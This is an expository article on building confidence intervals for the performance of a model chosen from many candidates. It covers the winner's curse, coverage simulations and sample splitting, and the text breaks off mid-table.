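# Confidence intervals for the performance of a model chosen from several candidates

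## What the interval is meant to cover, and how it is judged

A predictive model is a rule that uses the description of a case to guess something about it, such as whether an email is spam or whether a patient has a disease. Developers usually train several models for the same task, score each one, and keep the one that scores best. Because the score is based on a limited number of cases, a careful developer reports it with a confidence interval, a range of plausible values for how well the model will do on future cases. The standard formulas for this interval assume that the model was fixed in advance. Choosing the model with the best score breaks that assumption, because the winning score is on average too high (the "winner's curse"). Statisticians have proposed several ways to build an interval that accounts for the selection. Comparing them requires some shared vocabulary and a decision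 about which quantity the interval should contain.

### Candidates and their scores

The data for such a task consist of items, each with some measured features and a known label. A learning algorithm takes labelled items and returns a fitted model. Most algorithms have settings that the developer must choose before training, such as the maximum depth of a decision tree. Raschka (2018), in *Model Evaluation, Model Selection, and Algorithm Selection in Machine Learning*, calls these hyperparameters, to distinguish them from the parameters that training produces. An algorithm together with its settings is a configuration, and the same configuration gives a different fitted model on every data set. The candidates may be fitted models or configurations, and there can be many of them. Paraschakis, Castellani and colleagues (2024), in *Confidence Interval Estimation of Predictive Performance in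 the Context of AutoML*, tried 766 configurations on training sets, some of only 50 items, drawn from real data.

A model can do well on its training items by memorising them, so developers score it on others. In the textbook arrangement, they split the data into three sets. They fit the candidates on the training set, which is usually at least half of the items, then compare them on the validation set and pick one. They leave the test set (some authors say evaluation set) untouched until the end and report the chosen model's score on it.

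The simplest score is accuracy, the share of items that the model labels correctly. In an example from Rink (2025), *Confidence Limits for Prediction Performance*, a model correctly labels 59 of 84 positive items and 13 of 16 negative items, for an accuracy of 72%. Accuracy is misleading when one class dominates. If 95% of items are positive, a model that labels every item positive is 95% accurate, even though it can't distinguish the two classes. AUC, the area under the ROC curve, avoids this problem. It applies to models that give each item a number instead of just a label, and it equals the chance that a random positive item receives a higher number than a random negative one, with ties counting half. A perfect ranking has an AUC of 1, and guessing has an AUC of 0.5, as does the always-positive model.

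When there are only a few hundred items, setting some aside leaves noticeably less data for training. K-fold cross-validation uses every item for both training and testing. The developer divides the data into K equal parts, or folds (5 and 10 are common choices), trains on all folds but one, predicts the items in the fold left out, and repeats this for each fold. Each item then has one prediction from a model that did not train on it, and the average score over all items is the cross-validation estimate. Doing the same for every configuration fills a prediction matrix, with a row per item and a column per configuration. The developer picks the configuration with the best score and usually trains it once more on all the data. The final model is therefore not one of the K models that cross-validation scored, and it had more training data than any of them.

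### An interval for one fixed model

Suppose for now that there is only one model, so no selection takes place. A procedure yields 95% confidence intervals if, when we repeatedly draw new test sets of the same size from the same population and compute an interval from each, 95% of the intervals contain the model's true performance. The 95% therefore describes the procedure rather than any single interval. A given interval either contains the true performance or does not, and we cannot determine which from the data.

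Much of the literature on selected models reports only a lower bound and sets the upper end of the interval at the best possible score. A developer about to deploy a model mainly wants to know how bad it might be, and few people mind if it turns out better than expected. Paraschakis and colleagues give the example of a model with an estimated AUC of 0.70 and an interval from 0.3 to 1, which means the data don't rule out that it is no better than guessing. An ordinary two-sided 95% interval uses part of its 5% error allowance for cases where the true performance lies above the upper end. A one-sided interval uses the whole allowance for cases where it lies below the lower bound, so that bound can be higher. A lower bound can also be used to test whether a model beats a fixed standard. If a new diagnostic model must beat an existing one with 90% accuracy, a 95% lower bound above 90% amounts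 to rejecting, at the 5% level, the hypothesis that the new model's accuracy is 90% or less.

The arithmetic for accuracy is short because each prediction is either right or wrong. Let $n$ be the number of test items, $s$ the number the model gets right, $\hat p = s/n$ the observed accuracy and $p$ the true accuracy. If the items are independent draws, $s$ follows a binomial distribution, like the number of heads in $n$ tosses of a biased coin. Rink sets out three standard lower bounds for this case.

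The Wald bound treats $\hat p$ as normally distributed and subtracts a multiple of its estimated standard error, with $z = 1.645$ for a one-sided 95% bound:

$$L_{\text{Wald}} = \hat p - z\sqrt{\frac{\hat p(1-\hat p)}{n}}$$

The Wilson bound also relies on the normal distribution but handles the standard error differently. It asks of each possible accuracy $p_0$ whether the observed score would be surprisingly high if $p_0$ were the truth, and it uses the standard error that would then hold, $\sqrt{p_0(1-p_0)/n}$. The interval keeps every $p_0$ for which $\hat p$ lies no more than $z$ such standard errors above it. Solving for the smallest one gives

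$$L_{\text{Wilson}} = \frac{\hat p + \dfrac{z^2}{2n} - z\sqrt{\dfrac{\hat p(1-\hat p)}{n} + \dfrac{z^2}{4n^2}}}{1 + \dfrac{z^2}{n}}$$

The Clopper-Pearson bound drops the normal approximation and works with the binomial distribution itself. It is the smallest $p_0$ that would produce $s$ or more correct answers with a probability of at least 5%:

$$\sum_{i=s}^{n} \binom{n}{i} p_0^{\,i}(1-p_0)^{n-i} \ge 0.05$$

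On 72 correct answers out of 100 the three hardly differ. On a small test set with a perfect score they come apart:

| Lower bound (95%) | 72 of 100 correct | 20 of 20 correct |
|---|---|---|
| Wald | 64.6% | 100% |
| Wilson | 64.1% | 88.1% |
| Clopper-Pearson | 63.7% | 86.1% |

If a model answers all 20 test items correctly, the Wald formula estimates a standard error of zero and puts the lower bound at 100%, though 20 correct answers do not prove the model infallible. The formula's coverage is unreliable in small samples and for scores near 0 or 1. The Clopper-Pearson bound always has at least its stated coverage. Its coverage is usually higher than stated because the number of correct answers must be a whole number, and this makes the bound somewhat lower. All three bounds tighten as the test set grows. With 1,000 items at the same 72%, the Wald bound rises to 69.7%, so a developer with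 little data has to weigh using items for testing against using them for training.

AUC is not a share of correct answers, so these formulas do not apply to it. The bootstrap is a more general method that treats the test set as if it were the population. It draws $n$ items from the test set with replacement, recomputes the score, and repeats this many times. Raschka describes the percentile interval, which runs from the 2.5th to the 97.5th percentile of the recomputed scores. The 5th percentile gives a one-sided lower bound. Raschka's version trains a new model in every resample, but for one fixed model it is enough to resample the test items with their existing predictions.

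Bates, Hastie and Tibshirani (2021), in *Cross-validation*, write the ordinary interval for cross-validation as the average of the $n$ held-out errors, plus or minus $z$ times their standard deviation divided by $\sqrt n$ (with $z$ now set for two sides). This is the Wald interval again, which treats the $n$ errors as independent. The errors are dependent because every item that tests one of the K models has also helped to train the others, so the interval tends to be too narrow.

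### Coverage and tightness

Coverage is the share of repeated analyses in which the interval contains the true performance. The intended share is the nominal level, which is 95% throughout unless stated otherwise. A method's actual coverage can be higher or lower. Coverage that is too low is the worse error because it gives false assurance, whereas coverage that is too high means the interval is wider than it needs to be.

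High coverage is easy to get, since the interval from 0 to 1 contains every possible AUC but is uninformative. One-sided intervals are therefore also judged by their tightness, the true performance minus the lower bound, which is larger when the bound is more cautious. If a model's true AUC is 0.80 and the lower bound is 0.72, the tightness is 0.08. For the same model, the interval from 0 to 1 has a tightness of 0.80.

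Tightness alone is not enough to judge a method either. Suppose a developer reports the observed test score as the lower bound. For a fixed model, the score is right on average, so the average tightness is zero. That looks very good, but the bound lies above the true performance about half the time. Small tightness values are therefore an advantage only among methods that reach the nominal coverage level.

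How to combine the two measures is a matter of convention, and practice varies. Paraschakis and colleagues rank all methods whose coverage is not significantly below 95% ahead of the others. They order the first group by average tightness, and the rest by how far their coverage is from 95%. Their averages include runs in which the bound exceeded the true value, so some methods have negative tightness. Rink compares bounds only where they lie below the true value, and counts a bound that covers as better than any bound that does not. Leaving out the overshoots keeps them from counting in a method's favor, but it also means that tightness figures from the two works measure slightly different things.

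### Two meanings of performance

"True performance" is a single number for a fixed model and a fresh test set. When the analysis also covers training, the term can mean either of two quantities.

Write $D$ for the training data, $\hat f_D$ for the model that results from them, and $u$ for the score on a single new item with features $x$ and label $y$ (1 if the prediction is right and 0 if it is wrong, when the measure is accuracy). Then

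$$\theta_D = \mathbb{E}\left[\,u(\hat f_D(x),\, y) \mid D\,\right] \qquad\text{and}\qquad \theta = \mathbb{E}\left[\,\theta_D\,\right]$$

The first quantity, $\theta_D$, is the performance of the trained model, meaning its expected score on new items. The second, $\theta$, is the average performance of the procedure, meaning that expected score averaged over random training sets of the same size. The literature calls them conditional and unconditional performance. In *Constructing Confidence Intervals for "the" Generalization Error*, Schulz-Kümpel, Fischer and colleagues (2024) count errors instead of successes and call the two quantities risk and expected risk. They note that researchers often propose intervals without specifying which of the two they mean.

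The average performance of a training procedure can differ greatly from the performance of the model it produces. In a made-up example, a hospital trains a decision tree on 100 patients. On four out of five training sets, the algorithm finds the feature that really matters, and the tree is 90% accurate on new patients. On the fifth, it picks a feature that was informative in that sample only by chance, and the tree is 60% accurate. The procedure's average accuracy is $0.8 \times 90\% + 0.2 \times 60\% = 84\%$, although no single tree is 84% accurate. If a method always reports a lower bound of 80%, the bound is always correct for the procedure's average, but for the tree the hospital actually has, it is wrong one time in five, by 20 percentage points.

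Schulz-Kümpel and colleagues argue that the gap is negligible for an interval when a model's error approaches its limit faster than $1/\sqrt n$ as the training set grows, because the difference between one training set and the next then shrinks faster than the interval does. Simple models with a limited number of parameters can meet this condition, but flexible ones such as random forests, which average the votes of many decision trees, usually do not when there are many features, and for them the difference can be substantial.

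If the procedure includes choosing among configurations, its average performance also covers the data sets on which a different configuration would have been chosen. "The trained model" can also be ambiguous, because the model deployed may not be the one tested. Raschka suggests refitting the model on all the data after the test, since more data will probably improve it. The interval from the test set then applies to the earlier model, which was probably a little worse, and the developer has no untouched items left to score the new one.

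According to Bates and colleagues, someone deploying a particular model cares most about $\theta_D$, while a researcher comparing algorithms may care about $\theta$. Statisticians disagree on which of the two an interval for a selected model should cover, and on how well existing methods track $\theta_D$.

### Measuring coverage by simulation

Researchers cannot tell whether the interval from a single real analysis covered the truth, because the truth is unknown. They therefore test the method on simulated data. They specify a distribution, draw a data set from it, and run the whole analysis as a developer would, from training all the candidates to selecting one and calculating the bound. They then draw a much larger reserve sample from the same distribution and score the selected model on it. The run counts as a success if that score is at or above the bound. They repeat the whole process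 with new data hundreds or thousands of times, and the coverage is the share of runs that succeed.

Rink's main experiments use data sets of 400 items, 300 for training and validation and 100 for evaluation, and a reserve sample of 20,000. The reserve score is still an estimate, but its standard error is at most $\sqrt{0.25/20{,}000} = 0.0035$, or 0.35 percentage points, whereas an accuracy measured on 100 items can have a standard error of 5 points. Schulz-Kümpel and colleagues use 100,000 reserve items and count coverage separately for each meaning of performance. A model's reserve score in one run stands in for that run's $\theta_D$, and the average reserve score over many runs approximates $\theta$. The same set of intervals can therefore have two different coverages, so a coverage figure is hard to interpret without knowing whether it refers to $\theta_D$ or $\theta$.

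The distribution of real data is unknown, so researchers can only approximate a model's true performance. Paraschakis and colleagues took files of between 1,000 and about 49,000 items, drew 50 or 500 items at random for the analysis, and used the rest as the reserve. They did this 100 times per file. The data are more realistic than simulated data, but the repetitions all draw on the same finite pool, and the approximation of true performance is less accurate when the file is small.

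The number of runs limits what any such study can show. If a method's true coverage is 95%, the share observed in $R$ runs has a standard error of $\sqrt{0.95 \times 0.05 / R}$. One standard error on either side of 95% gives these ranges:

| Runs | Range |
|---|---|
| 100 | 92.8% to 97.2% |
| 500 | 94.0% to 96.0% |
| 1,000 | 94.3% to 95.7% |
| 5,000 | 94.7% to 95.3% |

Rink accepts any coverage within this range as consistent with the nominal level. This standard is strict, since a method with a true coverage of exactly 95% would fall outside the range in roughly a third of studies. A figure of 94.1% from 1,000 runs is therefore no reason for concern. Paraschakis and colleagues are more lenient, faulting a method only if an exact binomial test finds its coverage significantly below 95%. With 100 runs, a method passes if its interval covers the true value at least 91 times. A method with a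 true coverage of 90%, which misses twice as often as it should, would pass about 45% of the time.

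## Why an interval that ignores the selection falls short

A fixed model's test score is right on average because lucky and unlucky test sets balance out. When a developer scores several models and keeps the one with the highest score, that score is too high on average, because a model that had good luck is more likely to win. A naive interval is computed as if the winner had been the only candidate, so it doesn't correct for this bias.

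### The bias in the winning score

Let $K$ be the number of candidates (and no longer the number of folds). Candidate $k$ has true accuracy $p_k$ and test score $\hat p_k$, and each score is right on average, so $\mathbb{E}[\hat p_k] = p_k$. Whatever the scores turn out to be, the highest is at least as high as the score of any particular candidate $j$. The same must then hold for the averages:

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\max_k \hat p_k\right] \;\ge\; \mathbb{E}[\hat p_j] = p_j \quad \text{for every } j, \qquad\text{so}\qquad \mathbb{E}\left[\max_k \hat p_k\right] \;\ge\; \max_k p_k .$$

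This is a case of Jensen's inequality, by which the average of a convex function is at least the function of the average. In *Bootstrapping the Out-of-sample Predictions for Efficient and Accurate Cross-Validation*, Tsamardinos, Greasidou and colleagues (2017) use it to show that the cross-validation score of the best configuration is too optimistic. The argument does not require the scores to be independent or normally distributed, and it also applies to AUC. The two sides of the inequality are equal only if one particular candidate is certain to have the top score.

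The inequality compares the winning score with the accuracy of the best candidate, which may not be the one that won. An interval for the selected model has to cover the accuracy of the winner, $p_W$. The winning score exceeds that by

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\hat p_W - p_W\right] = \Big(\mathbb{E}\big[\max_k \hat p_k\big] - \max_k p_k\Big) + \Big(\max_k p_k - \mathbb{E}[p_W]\Big).$$

Berman, Zhang and Zhao (2026) derive this identity in *Valuing Winners* for experiments that compare several treatments. The last term is the regret, the performance lost by not always choosing the best candidate. Regret cannot be negative, so the score overstates the winner's accuracy by at least as much as it overstates the best candidate's. For example, if two models have true accuracies of 0.80 and 0.78 and are scored on 100 independent items each, the worse model wins about 36% of the time. On average, the winning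 score is 0.814 and the winner's true accuracy is 0.793, a gap of 2.2 percentage points, of which 0.7 is regret.

### From bias to missed coverage

A biased score does not have to ruin an interval, since an interval allows for some error. The question is how often the winner's luck exceeds that allowance. Suppose that all $K$ candidates are equally good and that their scores are independent and roughly normal, with the same standard error. The naive one-sided 95% bound lies 1.645 standard errors below the score, so for any one candidate it is too high when the score exceeds the true accuracy by more than 1.645 standard errors. That happens 5% of the time. Because the candidates are equally good, the winner is simply the one with the most luck. Its bound holds only if none of the $K$ candidates was lucky enough to break its own bound, so the naive bound covers with probability

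$$0.95^K .$$

For ten candidates this is 60%, and for a hundred it is 0.6%.

When the candidates are independent, coverage is lowest if they are all equally good. The winner's bound can fail only if at least one of the $K$ bounds fails, so coverage can't drop below $0.95^K$ whatever the true accuracies are. If the candidates differ in quality, a model whose bound fails may lose to a better one, and then its failure doesn't affect the winner's bound.

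A two-sided interval reaches 1.96 standard errors in each direction. It covers if the luckiest score is less than 1.96 standard errors too high, which has probability $0.975^K$, except in the rare case that every one of the scores is more than 1.96 standard errors too low. The coverage is

$$0.975^K - 0.025^K ,$$

or 78% for ten candidates and 8% for a hundred.

| Equally good candidates | Average excess of the winning score, in standard errors | Coverage, one-sided | Coverage, two-sided |
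|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 95% | 95% |
| 2 | 0.56 | 90% | 95% |
| 5 | 1.16 | 77% | 88% |
| 10 | 1.54 | 60% | 78% |
| 20 | 1.87 | 36% | 60% |
| 100 | 2.51 | 0.6% | 8% |

The two-sided interval does better because its lower end is further from the score. Selection pushes scores up, so the 2.5% allowance for scores that are too low goes almost unused, and the interval behaves like a one-sided bound with a nominal level of 97.5%. But it doesn't correct for the selection, and its coverage can be misleading. In the row for two candidates, coverage is exactly 95% and the upper end is almost never too low. The lower end, however, is too high in 4.9% of analyses, so a developer who relies on it runs about twice the intended 2.5% risk.

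Adding candidates can also reduce coverage sharply while increasing the bias only modestly. Going from 10 candidates to 100 raises the average winning score by only about one standard error. But the typical winner's score then exceeds its true performance by well over the 1.645 standard errors that the one-sided bound allows for, so coverage falls almost to zero.

### Ten models and 100 test items

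Suppose a developer has ten models, each with a true accuracy of 0.80, and scores them all on the same 100 test items. For now, treat the scores as independent. The best model gets 86 items right. The naive Wald lower bound is

$$0.86 - 1.645\sqrt{\frac{0.86 \times 0.14}{100}} = 0.803 ,$$

which is above the true accuracy. The developer would report, with 95% confidence, that the model is at least 80.3% accurate, and would be wrong.

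A score of 0.86 needs no unusual luck. Møllersen and Holsbø (2023), in *Inventing a coin-flip classifier*, give the exact distribution of the best score among $m$ independent classifiers of equal quality. If $X$ is the number of items one classifier gets right, then

$$P(\text{best score} \le x) = P(X \le x)^m .$$

A single model with a true accuracy of 0.80 gets 86 or more of 100 items right 8% of the time. At least one of ten such models does so with probability $1 - 0.92^{10}$, or about 57%. The average winning score is 85.96, and 86 is both the median and the most likely value. The winner scores between 84 and 88 in about three out of four repetitions.

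The Wald bound exceeds the true accuracy of 0.80 whenever the winner gets 86 or more answers right, so in this example it covers only 43% of the time, less than the 60% from the formula. The further drop comes from the Wald method itself, which covers only 92% of the time here even for one fixed model. At an observed accuracy of 0.86, it estimates the standard error as 0.035, but the true value is 0.040. The Wilson and Clopper-Pearson bounds for 86 correct answers are 0.793 and 0.790, both just below 0.80. They fail at 87 or more correct answers and cover 62% of the time. For a single model with this accuracy, both cover 95.3% of the time, so a better formula corrects the small-sample error but not the effect of selection.

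With enough candidates, even a useless model can score highly by chance. In an example from Møllersen and Holsbø, classifiers try to predict 20 tosses of a fair coin. Each classifier has a 0.02% chance of getting at least 90% right, but among 1,000 independent classifiers, the chance that at least one does is 18%.

### What makes the shortfall smaller

Real candidates are rarely equally good or independent, so the ten-model example is close to a worst case. According to Tsamardinos and colleagues, the size of the bias depends on the number of configurations, the correlation between their performances, the sample size, and how far the best configuration leads the rest. The table shows the effect of changing one or two of these at a time in the ten-model example. All figures use the normal approximation and the one-sided 95% bound.

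| Change to the example | Average excess of the winning score | Coverage |
|---|---|---|
| None | 6.2 points | 60% |
| Two candidates | 2.3 points | 90% |
| Correlation of 0.36 between scores | 4.9 points | 71% |
| Correlation of 0.75 between scores | 3.1 points | 83% |
| 400 test items | 3.1 points | 60% |
| One model at 0.90, the others at 0.80 | 1.8 points | 83% |
| One model at 0.90, the others at 0.80, 400 test items | less than 0.1 points | 95% |

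Scores on a shared test set are usually correlated, because some items are easy for every model and others are hard for all of them. An easy test set raises all the scores together, so one model is less likely to score well above the others by luck. If ten models are identical, there is effectively one candidate, and the naive interval is valid. But the correlation has to be fairly strong to help much. At a correlation of 0.36, the naive bound still fails in 29% of analyses. Møllersen and Holsbø simulated 1,000 classifiers with a true accuracy of 0.90 on 3,000 items. The winner averaged 0.917 when the classifiers were independent and 0.914 when each pair had a correlation of 0.36. They suggest that the bias is larger in young fields, where competing teams try very different models, than in mature ones, where most teams use variants of the same model.

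The bias shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt n$, so halving it takes four times as many test items. When the candidates are equally good, however, coverage stays at 60%, because the interval narrows at the same rate as the bias. More items do improve coverage when the candidates are unequal, because they make it easier to tell them apart. With 100 items, a model with a true accuracy of 0.90 still loses to one of nine weaker models about 14% of the time, and coverage is 83%. With 400 items it almost always wins, and coverage is back to 95%. A "clear leader" is therefore one whose lead is large compared with the standard error of the scores.

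When one model clearly leads, the naive interval needs no correction, and correcting it can even do harm. Berman and colleagues simulated experiments with two treatments and 20 to 100 participants, and compared the uncorrected estimate with several corrected ones. The uncorrected estimate had the least bias once the true difference reached 0.8 standard deviations, but it was not the best choice when the treatments were equally good. Zrnic and Fithian (2024), in *A Flexible Defense Against the Winner's Curse*, criticise several earlier corrections for producing intervals whose width does not depend on how obvious the winner is. However, the developer sees only the observed lead, which selection also inflates.

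Having few candidates helps most, but the count must include every candidate the developer tried, which may be far more than a paper reports. The count is especially unclear when a developer tunes the instructions given to a language model. Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Reliable LLM Evaluation*, describe tuning programs that write several versions of the instructions, score them on benchmark items, and use the scores to refine them. The items then influence which candidates exist as well as which one is chosen, so the best score may not estimate performance on new items.

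In *SOTA or Luck?*, Xu, Thomadsen and colleagues (2026) estimated how much the top score was inflated on public leaderboards for 14 language model benchmarks. They resampled each benchmark's tasks, ranked the models again, and measured how far the new winner's score exceeded its score on the original tasks. The estimates range from 0.09 to 3.86 percentage points, and the two largest, 3.07 and 3.86, come from benchmarks with only 50 tasks each. On SWE-bench Verified, which had 173 entries tested on 500 software engineering tasks, two systems tied for first at 79.2%, and the estimated inflation was 0.9 points.

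If those 173 entries had been equally good and independent, the normal approximation would give an inflation of almost 5 points. Differences in quality and shared task difficulty seem to have removed most of it. Xu and colleagues also simulated a benchmark with similar properties and known true scores. The winner's score there was 1.41 points too high on average, so the 0.9-point estimate may be somewhat low. Even 0.9 points matters for reading the leaderboard, because seven of the 13 increases in the top score during 2025 were smaller than that.

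Small medical and biological data sets are more prone to optimistic bias from model selection. Tsamardinos and colleagues report that with fewer than 100 items, the bias in AUC after cross-validation is often between 5% and 10%. Cross-validation also trains models on smaller sets, which lowers the performance estimate and can offset some of the optimism. Dependence between folds is a separate cause of undercoverage.

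### When naive intervals miss only moderately

A well-known comparison, *On Various Confidence Intervals Post-Model-Selection* (Leeb, Pötscher and Ewald, 2015), found that naive intervals, which ignore the selection, do fairly well after model selection in linear regression. Linear regression predicts an outcome from a weighted sum of features. The weights are called coefficients, and researchers often care about one of them, such as the effect of rainfall on the peak flow of a stream. They first use the data to choose which other features to include, and then compute the usual interval for that coefficient. Statisticians had long known that this interval can be badly wrong, and the paper examined how much its performance depends on the quantity it is supposed to cover.

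The traditional target of the interval is a feature's coefficient in the full model with all relevant features, which is a fixed number. Berk and colleagues proposed a different target in 2013, the coefficient the feature would have in the selected model if the outcome had no noise. This target changes with the selection, because the weight of rainfall, for example, depends on which other features are in the model.

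Leeb and colleagues simulated data with 30 observations and 10 features, using three different sets of feature values. They selected features with AIC and BIC, two criteria that reward a close fit and penalise extra features, and with the LASSO, which shrinks small coefficients to zero. In each setting they searched 10,000 sets of true coefficients for the one at which the interval did worst. These are the lowest coverages they found for naive 95% intervals:

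| Selection method | Target depends on the selected model | Target is fixed |
|---|---|---|
| AIC | 81% to 92% | 54% to 82% |
| BIC | 84% to 89% | 26% to 51% |
| LASSO | 93% to 95% | 1% to 10% |

The naive interval can fail almost completely when the target is fixed. Leaving out a relevant feature biases the coefficient of interest, and an interval that treats the smaller model as correct does not account for that bias. This problem disappears when the target depends on the selection, because each model's estimate is right on average for its own target. Coverage then stays above 80% even in the worst cases found. The LASSO results are the most extreme in both columns because LASSO nearly always chose the smallest possible model in those simulations. The selection hardly varied, so there was little to correct for, but the chosen model was usually wrong.

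The naive interval's moderate undercoverage in these regressions may not carry over to a selected prediction model, even though the target there, the performance of whichever model won, also depends on the selection. The undercoverage was moderate partly because the selection was based mainly on something other than the reported estimate. Under AIC, whether a second feature is included depends on how much it improves the fit, which is related to the first feature's estimated coefficient only as far as the two coefficient estimates are correlated. Leeb and colleagues show this exactly for a choice between two models. If the correlation is zero, selection has no effect on coverage. At a correlation of 0.9, the naive interval's lowest coverage is about 91% for the target that depends on the selection.

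A developer who picks the model with the highest accuracy and reports that accuracy is using the same number to select the model and to describe its performance. Leeb and colleagues mention the equivalent case in regression, a procedure that selects the model in which the coefficient of interest is largest relative to its standard error. They note that an interval for this procedure must be as wide as one that holds for all candidate models simultaneously to reach the nominal level. They leave the procedure out of their simulations because it is hard to justify in regression, where a large coefficient does not make a model better. In machine learning, however, choosing the highest score is normal. Their finding is sound for the problem they studied, but it can't be relied on for the score of a winning model, where coverage can fall to 60% with ten independent candidates.

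Other work on regression finds further problems with the naive interval, though mostly for the fixed target. Kabaila and Giri (2007), in *Upper Bounds on the Minimum Coverage Probability of Confidence Intervals in Regression*, prove for several common selection methods that letting the data decide about more features cannot raise the naive interval's minimum coverage. They also show that for methods such as AIC, the minimum coverage can be far below the nominal level at any sample size if the estimates are strongly correlated. Bachoc, Leeb and Pötscher (2014), in *Valid confidence intervals for post-model-selection predictors*, study the selected model's prediction for a new case rather than its coefficients, and find that naive intervals also fall short of their nominal minimum coverage there. Their target is an individual prediction, so the result can't be used to tell how far an interval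 for the model's accuracy would fall short.

### False promises in data-driven decisions

The same bias affects research that uses predictions to make decisions, where it can be much harder to remove. Bastani, Bastani and McLaughlin (2026), in *Winner's Curse Drives False Promises in Data-Driven Decisions*, study policies, meaning rules that assign an action to each person or case, such as a discount to a customer or a city to a refugee. Past data show only the outcome of the action that was taken. Researchers therefore often train a model to predict the outcome of every possible action, choose the actions with the best predictions, and report those predictions as the expected benefit. The policy is more likely to choose an action if the model overestimates its benefit.

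Bastani and colleagues reviewed 55 papers of this kind published in *Management Science* between 2015 and 2024. In 53 of them, the reported benefit came from a predictive model and was exposed to the winner's curse, and 35 of the 53 used the same model to choose the actions and to evaluate them. Only nine gave a confidence interval for the improvement, and none of those intervals accounted for the optimisation.

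A simulation of refugee assignment to 43 locations in the United States shows how large the error can be. The data were designed so that no assignment could raise the overall employment rate. Models trained on 33,000 simulated refugees were then used to assign 1,000 others. The standard evaluation estimated gains of around 60%, although the true gain was zero. Published studies of refugee assignment had estimated gains of 22% to 75%. The simulation shows that the method would have produced large estimates whether or not those gains were real, but it does not show that they were false.

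Part of this error has a different source from the bias in a winning test score. In the ten-model example, each score is right on average, and the bias comes entirely from choosing the highest. A model that predicts the outcomes of untried actions can consistently err in one direction, for example because it is too simple or was trained on few similar cases. A second model trained on separate data may repeat the error, so splitting the data does not guarantee an unbiased estimate. Bastani and colleagues contrast this with ordinary prediction, where researchers know the labels of held-out items and can measure a model's accuracy on them directly.

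## Testing only the selected model on fresh data

The standard remedy for the winner's curse is to score only the chosen model on an untouched test set and compute an ordinary interval from that new score alone. Rink and Brannath (2022), in *Post-Selection Confidence Bounds for Prediction Performance*, call this the default evaluation pipeline and report that most of the literature recommends it. Baygin, Dogan and Tuncer (2026), in *Model validation in machine learning*, still insist that test data play no role in development, and the program that *4Cast Lab* (2026) describes follows the same rule.

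### Why independence is enough

Call the selection data $S$, the test items $T$ and the winner $W$. Given $S$, the winner is one particular model. Because $T$ is independent of $S$, it is an ordinary random sample for judging that model, and a lower bound $L_W$ computed from it has its usual coverage:

$$P(L_W \le p_W \mid S) \ge 0.95 \ \text{ for every } S, \qquad\text{so}\qquad P(L_W \le p_W) \ge 0.95 .$$

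This argument does not use the rule that led from $S$ to $W$. The developer may take the highest score, prefer a simpler model that scored nearly as well, or drop a model because its errors looked odd on a plot. *Bootstrapping and Sample Splitting for High-Dimensional, Assumption-Lean Inference* (Rinaldo, Wasserman and G'Sell, 2019) requires validity under every selection rule for this reason. Real analyses involve plotting, removing outliers and trying transformations, and a method that allows for only some of these steps leaves room for unconscious bias. A fresh test set removes the need for a formula covering all such choices, which nobody could write down. The argument does not use the number of candidates either, so the interval is no wider after 10,000 candidates than after ten.

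The inequality holds for every $S$, so it also holds if we count only the repetitions in which a particular candidate wins. This is stronger than correct coverage averaged over all winners. The interval also covers the performance of the specific trained model that was tested, as long as the developer does not retrain it afterward.

All of this depends on the test items being independent of development. Baygin and colleagues give constructed examples of how independence can fail unnoticed. In one, the labels are random, so no model can do better than guessing. Choosing the features on the full data set before cross-validation produces an accuracy of 93.3%, against 51.7% when the features are chosen separately within each training fold. In another, a classifier of brain recordings scores 97.0% when recordings from the same person appear in both the training and test sets, and 71.0% when each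 person's recordings are all in one set. An interval around 97.0% would be valid for new recordings of people already in the training data, but the developer probably wants to know how the classifier performs on new people.

### Splitting the 100 items in half

Take the ten models with a true accuracy of 0.80 again, but use 50 items to choose the winner and the other 50 to test it. The winner's score on the selection half is now about 8.7 points too high on average, because the half is small, but the developer throws that score away. On the test half the winner is correct 80% of the time on average, like any other model of its quality. The Wilson and Clopper-Pearson bounds cover the truth in 95.2% of repetitions. Applied to the winning score on all 100 items, the same formulas covered it in only 62%. (The Wald bound, with its small-sample error, still covers only 90% of the time.)

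The drawback is that fewer items are left for the test, which reduces the lower confidence bound. A model that gets 40 of 50 items right has a Wilson lower bound of 69.3%, whereas 80 of 100 would give 72.7%.

A second cost does not show up when all the models are equally good. Suppose instead that one has a true accuracy of 0.90 and the other nine have 0.80. With all 100 items for choosing, the best model loses about 14% of the time. With 50 it loses 38% of the time, and the winner's average true accuracy falls from 88.6% to 86.2%. Dividing the items differently trades one cost for the other:

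| Items for choosing | Items for testing | Chance of missing the 90% model | Distance of the Wald bound below a score of 80% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 75 | 59% | 7.6 points |
| 50 | 50 | 38% | 9.3 points |
| 75 | 25 | 24% | 13.2 points |

The chances are calculated with the normal approximation. None of the three divisions is good, because 100 items are too few to both choose well among ten candidates and estimate the chosen model's performance well.

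The main objection to the standard advice is that selection and assessment compete for the same data. Rink and Brannath note that using more data for selection makes the assessment less reliable, while using more for assessment risks a weaker model. If the models also need training, even fewer items are left for both. Baygin and colleagues point out that a 20% test set from 120 items contains only 24. Even a model that got all 24 right would have a Clopper-Pearson lower bound of 88%. Raschka advises against a single held-out set when data are scarce. According to *A multiple testing framework for diagnostic accuracy studies with co-primary endpoints* (2019), earlier work by Westphal and Brannath found that testing several promising models instead of one gives higher statistical power and, on average, a better final model. In Rink and Brannath's simulations, testing several also worked better,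 at least in small samples.

Defenders of the split can reply that developers can calculate how many test items they need before any data come in, and decide then whether they can spare that many. For a model that scores about 80%, a Wald bound 5 points below the score takes about 173 test items, and one 2 points below takes about 1,080. With a few thousand items, holding some out hardly matters, and the developer gets a guarantee without having to model how the candidates are correlated or record how many there were. I think this reply succeeds for large data sets. It doesn't answer the objection for small ones, where developers can calculate how many test items they need but can't spare them.

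### What the theory says about the trade

Rinaldo and colleagues trace the idea of splitting back several decades and quote the statistician George Barnard, who called it "one of the most seriously neglected ideas in statistics". They work with $2n$ items, use half to select and fit a regression model, and use the other half for inference. One of their targets is the selected model's average absolute error on new cases. They use the ordinary Wald interval for the mean error on the second half, and its coverage is at least

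$$1 - \alpha - \frac{C}{\sqrt n}$$

for every selection rule and every distribution within fixed bounds, where $1-\alpha$ is the nominal level. The constant $C$ does not grow with the number of candidates. To get a result this general they alter the target slightly, capping extreme predictions and adding a little random noise so that the variance cannot vanish.

They then compare splitting with its main rival, intervals that hold for all candidates at once, in a simplified problem. There are $K$ unknown averages, and the analyst picks the one that looks largest and reports an interval for it. Their results, leaving out constants, are:

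| | Splitting | Simultaneous intervals on all the data |
|---|---|---|
| Possible shortfall in coverage | $1/\sqrt n$ | $\left((\log K)^7/n\right)^{1/6}$ |
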